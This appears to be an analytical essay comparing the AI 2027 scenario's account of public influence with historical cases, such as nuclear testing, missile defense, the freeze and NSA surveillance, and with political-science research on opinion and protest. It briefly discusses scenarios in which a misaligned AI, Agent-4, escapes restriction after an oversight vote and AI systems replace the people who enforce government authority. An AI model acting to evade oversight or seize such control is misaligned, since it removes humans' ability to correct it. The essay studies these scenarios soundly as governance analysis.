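President Dwight Eisenhower agreed to a pause in nuclear testing, which began in the fall of 1958. The Soviet Union abruptly ended it in 1961. When the United States resumed testing in response, 89 percent of Americans approved. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

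Protest seems to have had the most influence early on. Knopf (2018) points out in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that Eisenhower was open to arms control but had other ideas, such as his "Atoms for Peace" plan. Pressure at home and abroad convinced his administration that it had to give priority to ending nuclear tests. In March 1958, Eisenhower said in private that world opinion was more powerful than nuclear weapons in obliging America to follow certain policies (quoted by Bone in *Peace Through Protest?*).

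Graham agrees that opinion helped put a test ban on the agenda, but he gives fear of fallout only a limited role. He thinks support for a mutual agreement, Eisenhower's reading of the 1956 election, and technical and bureaucratic factors mattered more. He also blames activists for the treaty's limits, arguing that their campaign for a halt few voters wanted obscured the strong support for a mutual ban. President John F. Kennedy learned of that support only after he had decided to negotiate a limited treaty. This is probably too hard on the activists, because the two governments also couldn't agree on the inspections that a complete ban would have required.

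The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved nuclear tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, the part of the arms race that reached people's homes, and many campaigners then turned to other causes. Public pressure had restricted how governments tested weapons without limiting how many they built.

### Missiles close to home

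In September 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a $5 billion system of antiballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down Chinese warheads, even though he doubted that missile defense made sense. Graham considers public opinion the fundamental reason for the decision. President Lyndon Johnson worried that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap", and surveys suggest that he had judged voters correctly.

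The army then named ten possible sites, several of them near big cities. The interceptors would carry nuclear warheads, and residents of the suburbs around Boston, Chicago and Seattle did not want them nearby. In January 1969, more than a thousand people went to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, to confront army officers. About a week later, the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, suspended work on the sites. In March, President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with a system called Safeguard, whose first sites were next to missile fields in Montana and North Dakota.

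Opinion surveys had given some warning of this. In 1964, support for defending American cities was about ten points higher than support for putting missiles around the respondent's own city. The share of respondents who said they would rather live in a defended city than an undefended one fell from 65 percent that year to 49 percent by 1968.

Safeguard's opponents came within one senator's vote of stopping it. In August 1969, the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to cut off the program's funding. A tie defeats an amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it.

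Graham argues that most of the public supported the ABM, despite the close vote. Throughout the 1960s, more people supported building a defense than opposed it, and opponents made up only 5 to 25 percent. When pollsters in 1969 first asked whether people had an opinion at all, only about 40 percent did. The movement against the ABM included less than a tenth of the public and held protests in about half a dozen cities, but television coverage and organized lobbying gave many senators the impression that it represented the country.

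If Graham is right, a small, well-organized minority nearly achieved something that a silent majority didn't want. *AI 2027* describes the public mostly through polls and one large march, so it could easily miss a movement like this.

Suburban protest best explains why Nixon moved the sites away from cities. But Graham attributes the choice of missile fields as the new locations to conservative strategists who wanted to protect America's own weapons. The Vietnam War had also made voters and Congress more critical of military spending. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each country to two ABM sites. America finished only one, in North Dakota. The House of Representatives voted to shut it down in October 1975, one day after it became fully operational.

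In September 1979, President Jimmy Carter announced a plan to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada so that the Soviet Union wouldn't know where to aim. The plan would have used a huge amount of land and scarce water. Ranchers, environmentalists and Western Shoshone people opposed it, and in May 1981 so did the leaders of the Mormon church, to which most people in Utah belonged.

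President Ronald Reagan dropped the shelters that October. Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada, one of his closest political friends, disliked the plan. But Reagan's advisers also doubted that it would work, because the Soviet Union might be able to add warheads faster than America could add shelters. Reagan therefore had a credible military reason for his decision, and nobody can say what he would have done if the local church had supported the missiles. The air force eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos in Wyoming, where they stayed until 2005.

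### The freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal became the nuclear freeze movement. On June 12, 1982, between 700,000 and a million people rallied in New York, 70 to 100 times as many as attend the Washington protest in *AI 2027*. That November, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it. In national polls, about 70 percent or more generally favored a freeze.

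Even so, the freeze never became policy. The House passed a weakened resolution in 1983, the Senate didn't, and Reagan won 49 states the following year. This fits poorly with Graham's conclusion from earlier cases that support above 70 percent makes the political system do what the public wants. His own account suggests one reason the freeze failed. Most Americans had believed since 1945 that a defense against nuclear weapons was possible. In March 1983, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program to develop one, and Graham says this helped him defeat the freeze. Voters who wanted less danger from nuclear weapons could now support the President's program instead of the freeze.

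Knopf, who took part in the movement as a student, thinks it still changed what the government did. Reagan had wanted to finish a large buildup before holding new arms talks, but under pressure his administration began negotiating with the Soviets earlier than it had intended. Talks on long-range weapons began at the end of June 1982. Reagan had announced his proposal for them in May, before the New York rally, so the rally can't have been the cause, but the two years of organizing before it may well have been.

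European protests also contributed to an unexpected arms-control treaty. In 1981 Reagan offered the "zero option", under which America would cancel its new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. At an event summarized in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the retired arms negotiator Stan Riveles described the offer as a ploy. The administration expected the Soviets to refuse and made the offer largely to win public support for deploying the American missiles. But in 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating these weapons.

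### Who restrained the arms race?

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that public opinion was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons. He was active in the peace movement and had assumed that it achieved little, since the bomb was still legal. He changed his mind after reading government records, which, as Bone describes them, showed Western officials constantly worrying about protest. Wittner found three waves of activism, in the late 1940s, around 1960 and in the early 1980s, and he argues that each led governments to act.

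One of Wittner's best pieces of evidence comes from the Vietnam War. He argues that the threat of Soviet or Chinese retaliation doesn't explain why the United States never seriously considered using nuclear weapons there. Nixon complained that using them would have caused an uproar at home and abroad that damaged his whole foreign policy. He had little reason to invent a limit he resented, although he could also have been looking for someone to blame.

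Other accounts of the same events give protest a much smaller role. According to one popular account, American military strength and resolve won the Cold War. Another credits deterrence, the fear of retaliation. *The emergence of cooperation* (2009) gives a key role to a community of American experts, whose theories and models led both governments to think in terms of arms control. At the Wilson Center, David Patterson, a former editor of the State Department's historical documents, called the movement only one of several important influences on fairly pragmatic leaders. Riveles agreed that he and his colleagues had to respond to it every day, but recalled that they were also trying to change public opinion themselves.

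Wittner's timing argument has a weakness, because the same events can cause both protests and policy changes. The *Lucky Dragon* accident and the collapse of relations between the superpowers around 1980 alarmed diplomats as well as pacifists. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, tried to separate such causes with a statistical analysis of several factors. He found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. This supports part of Wittner's argument, but there were too few such decisions for the statistics alone to settle the matter.

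Some of what the Soviet leadership did was itself partly a delayed result of the activists' movement. Gorbachev's advisers included several veterans of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West had been discussing disarmament since 1957. His foreign minister cited the philosopher Bertrand Russell's old appeal for a new way of thinking.

The most convincing account is Knopf's, in which protesters and experts have different roles. Protest can force a government to "do something", or can move one proposal to the top of the list. Once serious negotiations begin, protesters have little influence over the details, though they can become useful again when a president needs votes in the Senate. This account fits the test ban and the freeze. It also resembles the AI scenarios, where the public has more influence over whether leaders act than over what they do.

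### Surveillance in the open

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a Pentagon research agency started a program called Total Information Awareness (TIA) to search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and purchases, for patterns that might reveal terrorists. The program wasn't strictly secret, but few people had heard of it until the *New York Times* described it in November 2002. Its head was John Poindexter, whose conviction for lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair a court had overturned. Its logo showed an eye on top of a pyramid, looking at the Earth.

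Civil liberties groups on the left and right were appalled by Total Information Awareness (TIA). In February 2003, Congress limited the program's use against Americans and demanded a report on it. In May, the Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness. John Poindexter, who ran the program, resigned in August after senators discovered that his office was also planning a market in which traders could bet on political violence in the Middle East. In late September, Congress cut off TIA's funding.

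The public had ended TIA as a visible program but had much less influence over its software. A classified section of the same law allowed some tools for foreign intelligence to survive. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of TIA had moved to a research group at the NSA under new code names, including "Basketball" and "Topsail".

The NSA's history shows that a disclosure can be ignored. In May 2006, *USA Today* reported that the agency was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans. Officials wouldn't confirm it, and the collection continued with the approval of a secret court. On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published one of that court's orders, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Both newspapers described much the same program, but the *Guardian* had a document, which made denial impossible and gave civil liberties groups the evidence they needed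 to sue.

Public opinion turned against the program in the months after the leak. In July 2013, the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data and 44 percent disapproved. That month, the House voted 217 to 205 against ending the bulk collection of phone records. By January 2014, only 40 percent approved of the data collection and 53 percent disapproved.

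In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's phone program went beyond what the law allowed. The law was also about to expire, so opponents in the Senate could win concessions by delaying its renewal. On June 2, President Barack Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection later that year. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a judge's approval to request them.

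Public opinion helped, but the court ruling and the deadline may have mattered more. Technology companies were also lobbying for reform because they feared losing foreign customers. The government was giving up little, since an official oversight board had reported in 2014 that it couldn't find a single case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

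Officials fought harder for surveillance they considered useful. Section 702 lets the NSA obtain foreigners' messages from American companies, including their correspondence with Americans. Snowden exposed this collection too, but Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024. Even the replacement for the phone program gathered more than 500 million call records in 2017, before the agency shut it down because of repeated errors.

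### From disclosure to policy change

Each delay in the table runs from when people outside the government could first object to a specific program or policy to the first major change. The delay for the phone records, for example, is 24 months, from June 5, 2013, to June 2, 2015. The freeze had no single disclosure, so its delay runs from Forsberg's proposal.

| Program or policy | Public could object from | First major change | Months | What continued |
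|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | August 1945, Hiroshima | August 1946, civilian control | 12 | Weapons production and secrecy |
| Hydrogen bomb | November 1949, *Washington Post* story | January 1950, Truman commits to it | 2.5 | The program, with more support |
| Atmospheric testing | March 1954, *Lucky Dragon* | Fall 1958, pause in testing | 56 | Tests resumed in 1961 and moved underground after 1963 |
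| Sentinel | September 1967, McNamara's announcement | March 1969, Nixon moves the sites | 18 | Missile defense, away from cities |
| MX shelters | September 1979, Carter's announcement | October 1981, Reagan drops them | 25 | The missile, in Wyoming |
| Nuclear buildup | April 1980, freeze proposal | June 1982, arms talks | 26 | The buildup |
| Total Information Awareness | November 2002, *New York Times* story | September 2003, Congress ends funding | 11 | Some tools, at the NSA |
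| NSA phone records | June 2013, Snowden's leak | June 2015, USA Freedom Act | 24 | Other surveillance |

The median delay is 21 months, about ten times the two months in *AI 2027*. Only the hydrogen bomb's delay comes close to two months, and in that case Truman's decision sped up the weapon's development. Excluding the hydrogen bomb, the shortest delay is 11 months.

These figures depend heavily on the starting date chosen. The phone records case lasts 109 months instead of 24 if it begins with the *USA Today* report, and the treaty on atmospheric tests took 113 months. Famous cases are also more likely to involve a change. If the public disliked a program but the government never altered it, there is no delay to measure, so the true typical wait may be longer.

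However, most of these governments were in no hurry, and they took some smaller steps much faster. Congress first restricted TIA after just over three months. Laird suspended work on Sentinel about a week after the meeting in Reading. He could act that quickly because a defense secretary can stop construction without a new law.

*AI 2027* therefore seems realistic in having Congress send subpoenas but pass no law to stop Agent-4 before December. This history doesn't rule out the slowdown ending, because the Oversight Committee can restrict Agent-4 by a vote, much as Laird could halt the bulldozers. However, people near the Sentinel sites had been organizing for months before he halted them. Americans in *AI 2027* have at most a few weeks between the leak and the vote, so they would have to rely on existing groups and allies.

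Opponents of these older programs could also try again after losing. Sentinel's critics fell one vote short in 1969, and six years later the House voted to close what was left of the system. In the race ending, by contrast, the public has no other real chance after the committee's 6–4 vote.

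## How often does public opinion change policy?

Famous weapons and surveillance programs are an unrepresentative sample of government decisions. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by collecting hundreds of survey questions on many subjects and checking what the government did afterwards. They use these comparisons to measure responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes when public opinion changes.

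In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) examined American survey questions asked more than once between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 cases in which opinion had clearly shifted, and followed each policy until about a year after the shift. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43 percent of the cases and in the opposite direction in 22 percent. In most of the rest it didn't move. When policy changed, then, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. It followed opinion more often when the shift was large and lasting and people cared about the issue.

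Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion. But a single event, such as a terrorist attack, can change both at once, as events did in Wittner's history of the arms race.

### Agreement and influence

Policy can also match what most people want because someone more powerful wants the same thing. Suppose the government considers 100 proposals, and rich and average voters agree on 80 of them. A government that always obeys the rich will still give average voters what they want 80 percent of the time. It would make the same decisions if average voters held the opposite opinions, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they influence policy.

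Only the 20 proposals on which average voters and the rich disagree can show whose opinion counts. If average voters get their way on all 20, the government is following them, and if they get their way on none, it is following the rich. A result of 10 out of 20 is harder to interpret, because the two groups could be equally influential or the government could be ignoring both and following a third group.

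The political scientist Martin Gilens collected surveys on 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002, and recorded which ones the government adopted within four years. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used his data to compare people in the middle of the income range with people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine-tenths of the country. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the proposals, or 90 percent. On the other 185, the outcome matched what the richer majority wanted 98 times and what the middle-income majority wanted 87 times.

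Of the middle's 87 wins, 67 came from proposals that it opposed and that failed, as most proposals do, so the result is less equal than it sounds. Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, reports from the same data that 588 proposals passed in all, including 23 percent of those that neither majority wanted. Combining his figures with those of Branham and colleagues gives the adoption rate for each combination of majority positions.

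| Who favored the proposal | Number of proposals | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither majority | 616 | 23% |
| The middle only | 78 | 26% |
| The rich only | 107 | 37% |
| Both majorities | 978 | About 40% |

Support from the middle raises a proposal's chances by only about three percentage points, whether or not the rich agree. Support from the rich raises them by about 14. These gaps are rough because the two middle rows contain few cases. They also don't prove that politicians were listening to the rich, since business lobbies often want the same things. About 60 percent of the proposals that both groups wanted still failed.

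### Do average citizens have any influence?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used a statistical model to estimate the effect that average citizens, the rich, and a set of 43 interest groups each had on policy, holding the other two constant. When the model included only average citizens, their support had a large effect, 0.64 on the model's scale. When it also included the rich and the interest groups, the effect of average citizens fell to 0.03, while the effect of the rich was 0.76. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and news outlets around the world reported that America was an oligarchy.

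This method has trouble when two groups want nearly the same things, as these two do. Bashir tested it on simulated data in which average citizens had slightly more than half as much influence as the rich. In more than a fifth of his trials, the model still estimated their influence at essentially zero. Gilens replied in *Simulating representation* that he had resampled his real data 2,000 times and found almost exactly the same margins of error as before, small enough to distinguish the two groups' influence. That is a reasonable response to the concern that his result was due to chance, but it doesn't help if the model is wrong, and the result depends on a large correction for survey error.

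Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found that the results are sensitive to the size of this correction, which he thinks is too large. He also found that another of Gilens's tests can hide influence that exists, because it used only proposals that one income group supported much more than another. That restriction seems sensible because it drops the cases in which everyone agrees.

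An invented example shows how combining different kinds of proposals can hide the effect of support from the poor, a problem statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Among proposals the rich like more than the poor do, those with 30 percent support from the poor pass 40 percent of the time, and those with 50 percent support pass 50 percent of the time. Among proposals the poor like more, those with 60 percent support from the poor pass 35 percent of the time, and those with 80 percent support pass 45 percent of the time. In both sets, 20 points more support from the poor raises the chance of passing by 10 points. But a single line fitted to all four results is almost flat, because the proposals with the least support from the poor come from the set that passes more often.

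Enns created 1,000 simulated datasets in which rich and poor had equal influence. When he applied Gilens's test to them, it typically gave estimates of no influence for the poor and three times the true influence for the rich. Even a corrected test shows influence for both groups when only one has any. Enns therefore concludes that the data can't show which income group the government follows. He finds that the public as a whole has at least as large an effect on policy as business groups do. This is good evidence that policy and opinion move together, but it doesn't show that average citizens would win a dispute with the rich, because the public as a whole includes the rich.

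Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that policy is about what it would be if the government represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, answered that the middle class doesn't get its way often enough to be satisfied. In a rejoinder, *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns calculated that treating the two groups equally would have changed only about 20 outcomes, or 1.1 percent of the proposals. Even so few outcomes could matter a great deal if one were a decision about superintelligence.

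None of these studies measures the influence of the people who run AI companies. The "rich" in the data are people at the 90th percentile, which in 2022 meant a family income of about $155,000, or what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. In a blog post about the new findings, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman tells Enns that the very rich presumably have much more influence than this group, and Enns agrees. One of Gelman's readers adds that the main power of the very rich may be to influence which ideas become proposals. Studies like Gilens's could miss that power, because pollsters mostly ask about policies that politicians are already discussing. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, most voters want AI to stop in March 2028 but no candidate offers to stop it, and such a study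 might never count that as a defeat for the public.

### When leaders pay more attention

Averages over 1,779 proposals hide large differences between issues. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and law on 39 policies in all 50 American states. State law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but more often on issues that drew a lot of public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, Pepper Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as few voters were watching.

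Officials also become more careful as an election approaches. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied more than 22,000 sentences imposed by Pennsylvania judges, who must periodically win a public vote to keep their jobs. Judges gave longer sentences for violent crimes as their next election drew near. The election dates are fixed years in advance, so the judges can't have chosen them to suit the public mood. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes on Agent-4 about 13 months before a presidential election, and most of its members will never face voters.

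Organized groups can turn a vague public mood into a specific demand and keep making it after news coverage fades. In the figures from Enns, business groups have about twice the effect of mass-based groups such as unions. Bashir attributes this partly to the larger number of business groups in the data. Once Gilens and Page adjusted for the number of groups, the two kinds had roughly equal influence. Money doesn't guarantee success. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 lobbying issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), and on about 60 percent of them, nothing changed in four years. Groups find it much easier to defend an existing policy than to get a new one.

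Leaders also have to know what people think. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal, then gave a randomly chosen half of the state house's legislators the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that these legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. But for *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered similar information to 2,346 American legislators. Only 11 percent looked at it, and those who did became no better at judging what their constituents thought. The New Mexico experiment concerned a single prominent vote that was about to happen, and politicians may be most interested in their constituents' opinions at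 such times.

### War and foreign policy

Foreign policy is a harder test of public influence because leaders have more secrets and can point to an enemy. *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page, 2005) compared officials' views between 1974 and 2002 with those of business leaders, experts, unions and the public. Officials' views most closely tracked those of internationally minded business leaders, followed by those of experts. The public had considerably less effect except under particular conditions. In most of the AI scenarios, company executives and experts are also the people present when decisions are made.

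Military spending follows opinion more closely. In *Public Opinion and the Common Defense* (1992), Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett found that changes in American military spending between 1965 and 1990 followed changes in public opinion, though spending responded more to Soviet military spending. The White House in *AI 2027* similarly worries about angry voters, but more about China.

These studies can't easily show that opinion caused a decision, so Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo ran an experiment for *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (2020). They asked members of the Israeli parliament to imagine a military crisis and randomly varied what each member was told about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force if they read that the public favored it, and they expected that going against the public would do them serious political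 harm. The crisis was hypothetical and the answers carried no risk to anyone's career, but few experiments include people who vote on military questions. This one suggests that politicians respond to public opinion even on national security.

Public pressure often fails when the main parties agree with each other. Many NATO countries kept troops in Afghanistan although their voters disliked the war. In *Elite Consensus as a Determinant of Alliance Cohesion*, Sarah Kreps (2010) found that leading politicians on both sides supported the mission, so voters had no major party to switch to. In Britain, the leaders of the two largest parties backed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the country went to war despite huge protests. But in August 2013 the opposition and 39 members of the governing coalition voted against preparing to strike Syria, which most of the public opposed, and the government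 lost by 285 votes to 272.

The committee's 6–4 votes in *AI 2027* resemble the British Parliament's vote on Syria more than its vote on Iraq. But MPs knew that their constituents could see how they had voted, while the committee's members mainly answer to one another.

### What protest achieves

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, has the best-known numbers on protest. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is mainly because far more people can join a nonviolent campaign, including people the regime depends on. In Iran in late 1978, striking workers cut off most of the Shah's oil exports. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army changed sides,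 and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country within days.

Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once its peak participation reached 3.5 percent of the population. Activists turned this into the "3.5% rule". In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth described it as a rule of thumb and added two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain after 2011. Only 18 campaigns in the expanded data reached the threshold, and 16 of them succeeded. Most successful campaigns never reached it. People also join when a government already looks weak, so high turnout can be a result of a campaign's strong prospects as well as a cause of its success. Since 2010, only about a third of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded, a lower rate than before.

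The rule also concerns overthrowing governments, mostly undemocratic ones, and is little help in estimating how many people it takes to change one policy in a democracy. The table compares the Washington protest in *AI 2027* with some real ones.

| Protest | Participants | Share of the country's population |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-AI protest in *AI 2027*, late 2026 | 10,000 | 0.003% |
| March on Washington, 1963 | About 250,000 | 0.13% |
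| Nuclear freeze rally in New York, 1982 | 700,000 to 1 million | 0.3–0.4% |
| Iraq War march in London, 2003 | 750,000 to 2 million | 1.3–3.4% |
| George Floyd protests, United States, 2020 | 15 to 26 million over several weeks | 4.5–8% |

The protest in *AI 2027* would have to be about 1,200 times larger, with 12 million people, to reach 3.5 percent of Americans. But a protest's size alone does little to predict whether policy will change. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act less than a year after the relatively small March on Washington in 1963, though many other protests and President Kennedy's assassination came in between. Britain invaded Iraq less than five weeks after the London march against the war. The protests over George Floyd's murder by a police officer were probably the largest in American history, and many states and cities changed their policing laws, but a national reform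 bill failed in the Senate.

Researchers can use rain to measure the effect of protests, because it keeps people at home without otherwise changing their politics. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compares places where it did and didn't rain on April 15, 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held its first large rallies. More people attended where it stayed dry, and in those places the local movement grew stronger and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote, and members of Congress from those districts voted more conservatively. The rallies came 19 months before the election, so the movement had time to recruit members and choose candidates.

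Protest can also turn voters against the protesters' cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests increased the Democratic share of the vote in nearby counties by about 2 percent. Violence by protesters in 1968 moved white voters toward the Republicans, probably by enough to elect Richard Nixon.

Politicians seem to judge a protest partly by whether its members agree. In *Demonstrating Power*, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian politicians different versions of a television report about a demonstration. Large crowds and crowds that agreed on what they wanted had the most effect on how important the politicians thought the issue was and what they said they would do. In *AI 2027*, people angry about the leak can't agree on a demand, so even a very large crowd might have sent a weak signal.

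### Do these findings apply to the scenarios?

The research on salience and divided elites applies fairly well to October 2027 in *AI 2027*, when the public is paying attention, the committee is split, and human officials still make the decision. Protest could work as a signal even without a strike, because the marchers only have to persuade one or two committee members. The research applies about as well to the 2028 campaign in *AI 2040*, where a president who needs votes has a year or more to hear from voters.

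The short time available is a much bigger problem. Gilens counted proposals the government adopted within four years, and Page and Shapiro allowed about one year. The Tea Party's effects took more than a year and a half to reach Congress. In the race ending, the public has about two months. A study that counted only policy changes made that quickly would find much less responsiveness, even if the government listened carefully to the public.

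Policy tends to stay the same, which also works against the public in the AI scenarios. When average voters in Gilens's data won a dispute with the rich, they had usually opposed a change that then failed. In the scenarios, development continues if the government does nothing, so people who want to stop it have to get a new policy adopted, which is harder. They do better where a project needs permission, because they only have to block it.

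Chenoweth and Stephan's results depend most on leaders needing people's cooperation. The Shah needed oil workers and Marcos needed soldiers, but in *AI 2027* robots can do both jobs by 2029. A march of 12 million people would still embarrass such a government and might persuade officials who cared about public opinion, but it would no longer threaten to stop the economy or leave the government without an army. The twentieth-century record is therefore a poor guide to whether such a campaign would succeed after automation, and it probably overstates the chance of success.

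An election can remove a president who doesn't need voters' labor, but only if officials, courts and soldiers enforce the result. If AI systems do those jobs, enforcement depends on whose orders the systems follow. The studies of judges and Israeli legislators assume that officials who lose public support can lose their jobs, so their findings apply in 2030 only if that is still true.

Taxes are a less certain case. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. He suggested that governments with oil money can tax people less and spend more on favors and security forces. The slowdown ending describes a similar effect when it compares future America to a poor country with giant oil fields. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed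 countries over many decades and found that becoming more dependent on oil generally didn't make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. But its government still needed Norwegians to run the country, and the governments in these scenarios might eventually not need their citizens for that either.

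## How does the real public of 2025 and 2026 compare?

In 2025 and 2026 the public still had all the leverage that it later loses in the scenarios. *AI 2027* has a few sentences about the public in those two years, most of them about late 2026. But some of its predictions for 2027 have already come true in some form, so the later chapters are worth checking too.

### Protests

In the story, 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington in late 2026. The largest real protest aimed mainly at AI seems to have been about a tenth of that size. PauseAI, a group that wants a moratorium on advanced AI, drew around 1,000 people on November 21, 2026, to what it called its largest rally so far, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Two weeks later, hundreds of people marched through London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

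Earlier crowds were smaller. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes several from early 2026. In September, Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside a software conference.

| Protest in 2026 | Main complaint | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year, Virginia's state capital | Data centers | 200 | Platformer |
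| Early in the year, offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | AI in general | Up to 500, by the organizers' count | Platformer |
| Early in the year, OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters | Military contract | About three dozen | Platformer |
| September 17, San Francisco | The AI race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| November 21, PauseAI rally | Advanced AI | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| December 5, London | AI and data centers | Hundreds | Mills |

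Activists also held a nationwide protest in October. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the protest outside OpenAI's headquarters, where people called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for new rules from Congress. The total turnout across cities might be larger than that of any single rally, but the story's 10,000 people all gather in one place.

Americans still protest in large numbers, but few have protested about AI. Organizers of the "No Kings" protests against President Donald Trump counted about seven million people in October 2025.

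*AI 2027* may still be right about the size of the protests, even if they come later than it predicted. Its late-2026 events are set about 19 months after its publication. If reality moves at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, as the AI Futures Project estimated, those events should happen 21 to 27 months after publication, between January and July 2027. That estimate is mostly about technology, though, and there is no obvious reason why protests would be delayed by the same amount.

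The marchers in the story fear for their jobs, but real protesters have had a wider range of complaints, including electricity use, military AI, surveillance and human extinction. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes an early example in Pittsburgh, where President Trump spoke in July 2025 at a summit about building data centers in Pennsylvania. Speakers complained about the environment and about putting an international arms race ahead of local concerns. Many signs were against Trump or large corporations in general. Riot police dispersed the crowd.

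### An old dislike

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's net approval at −35 percent in July 2027. Most major surveys measure opinion of AI rather than of one company, so the comparison is indirect. Someone can dislike AI as a whole and still like the company whose chatbot they use.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a balance of −43 points. Another 37 percent chose a middle answer. The wording of the question affects the balance a good deal. McGuire cites 26 percent of voters as positive and 46 percent as negative, a balance of −20 points.

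The story's −35 percent falls between these two results, and the public already held similarly negative views of AI before 2026. Pew found almost the same balance in August 2023, when 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. This measure has hardly changed through three years of rapid progress. AI was already unpopular when Kokotajlo's team wrote the story, so an unpopular AI company in 2027 was a fairly safe prediction.

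Some particular worries have grown. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 27 percent of American workers feared that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has also risen over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

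By October 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report these figures in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The data apparently come from a survey of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center (2026) conducted from September 24 to 28. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

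President Trump has nevertheless cited competition with China as his reason for not slowing down, as the White House does in *AI 2027*. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI. But in another AP-NORC survey that autumn, 64 percent disapproved of his performance as president, so many of the 67 percent may simply have disliked Trump.

Saying AI is moving "too fast" is also a weaker complaint than the one in the slowdown ending, where most people in March 2028 want AI to stop. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want it to slow down.

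### Why so few people call AI the biggest problem

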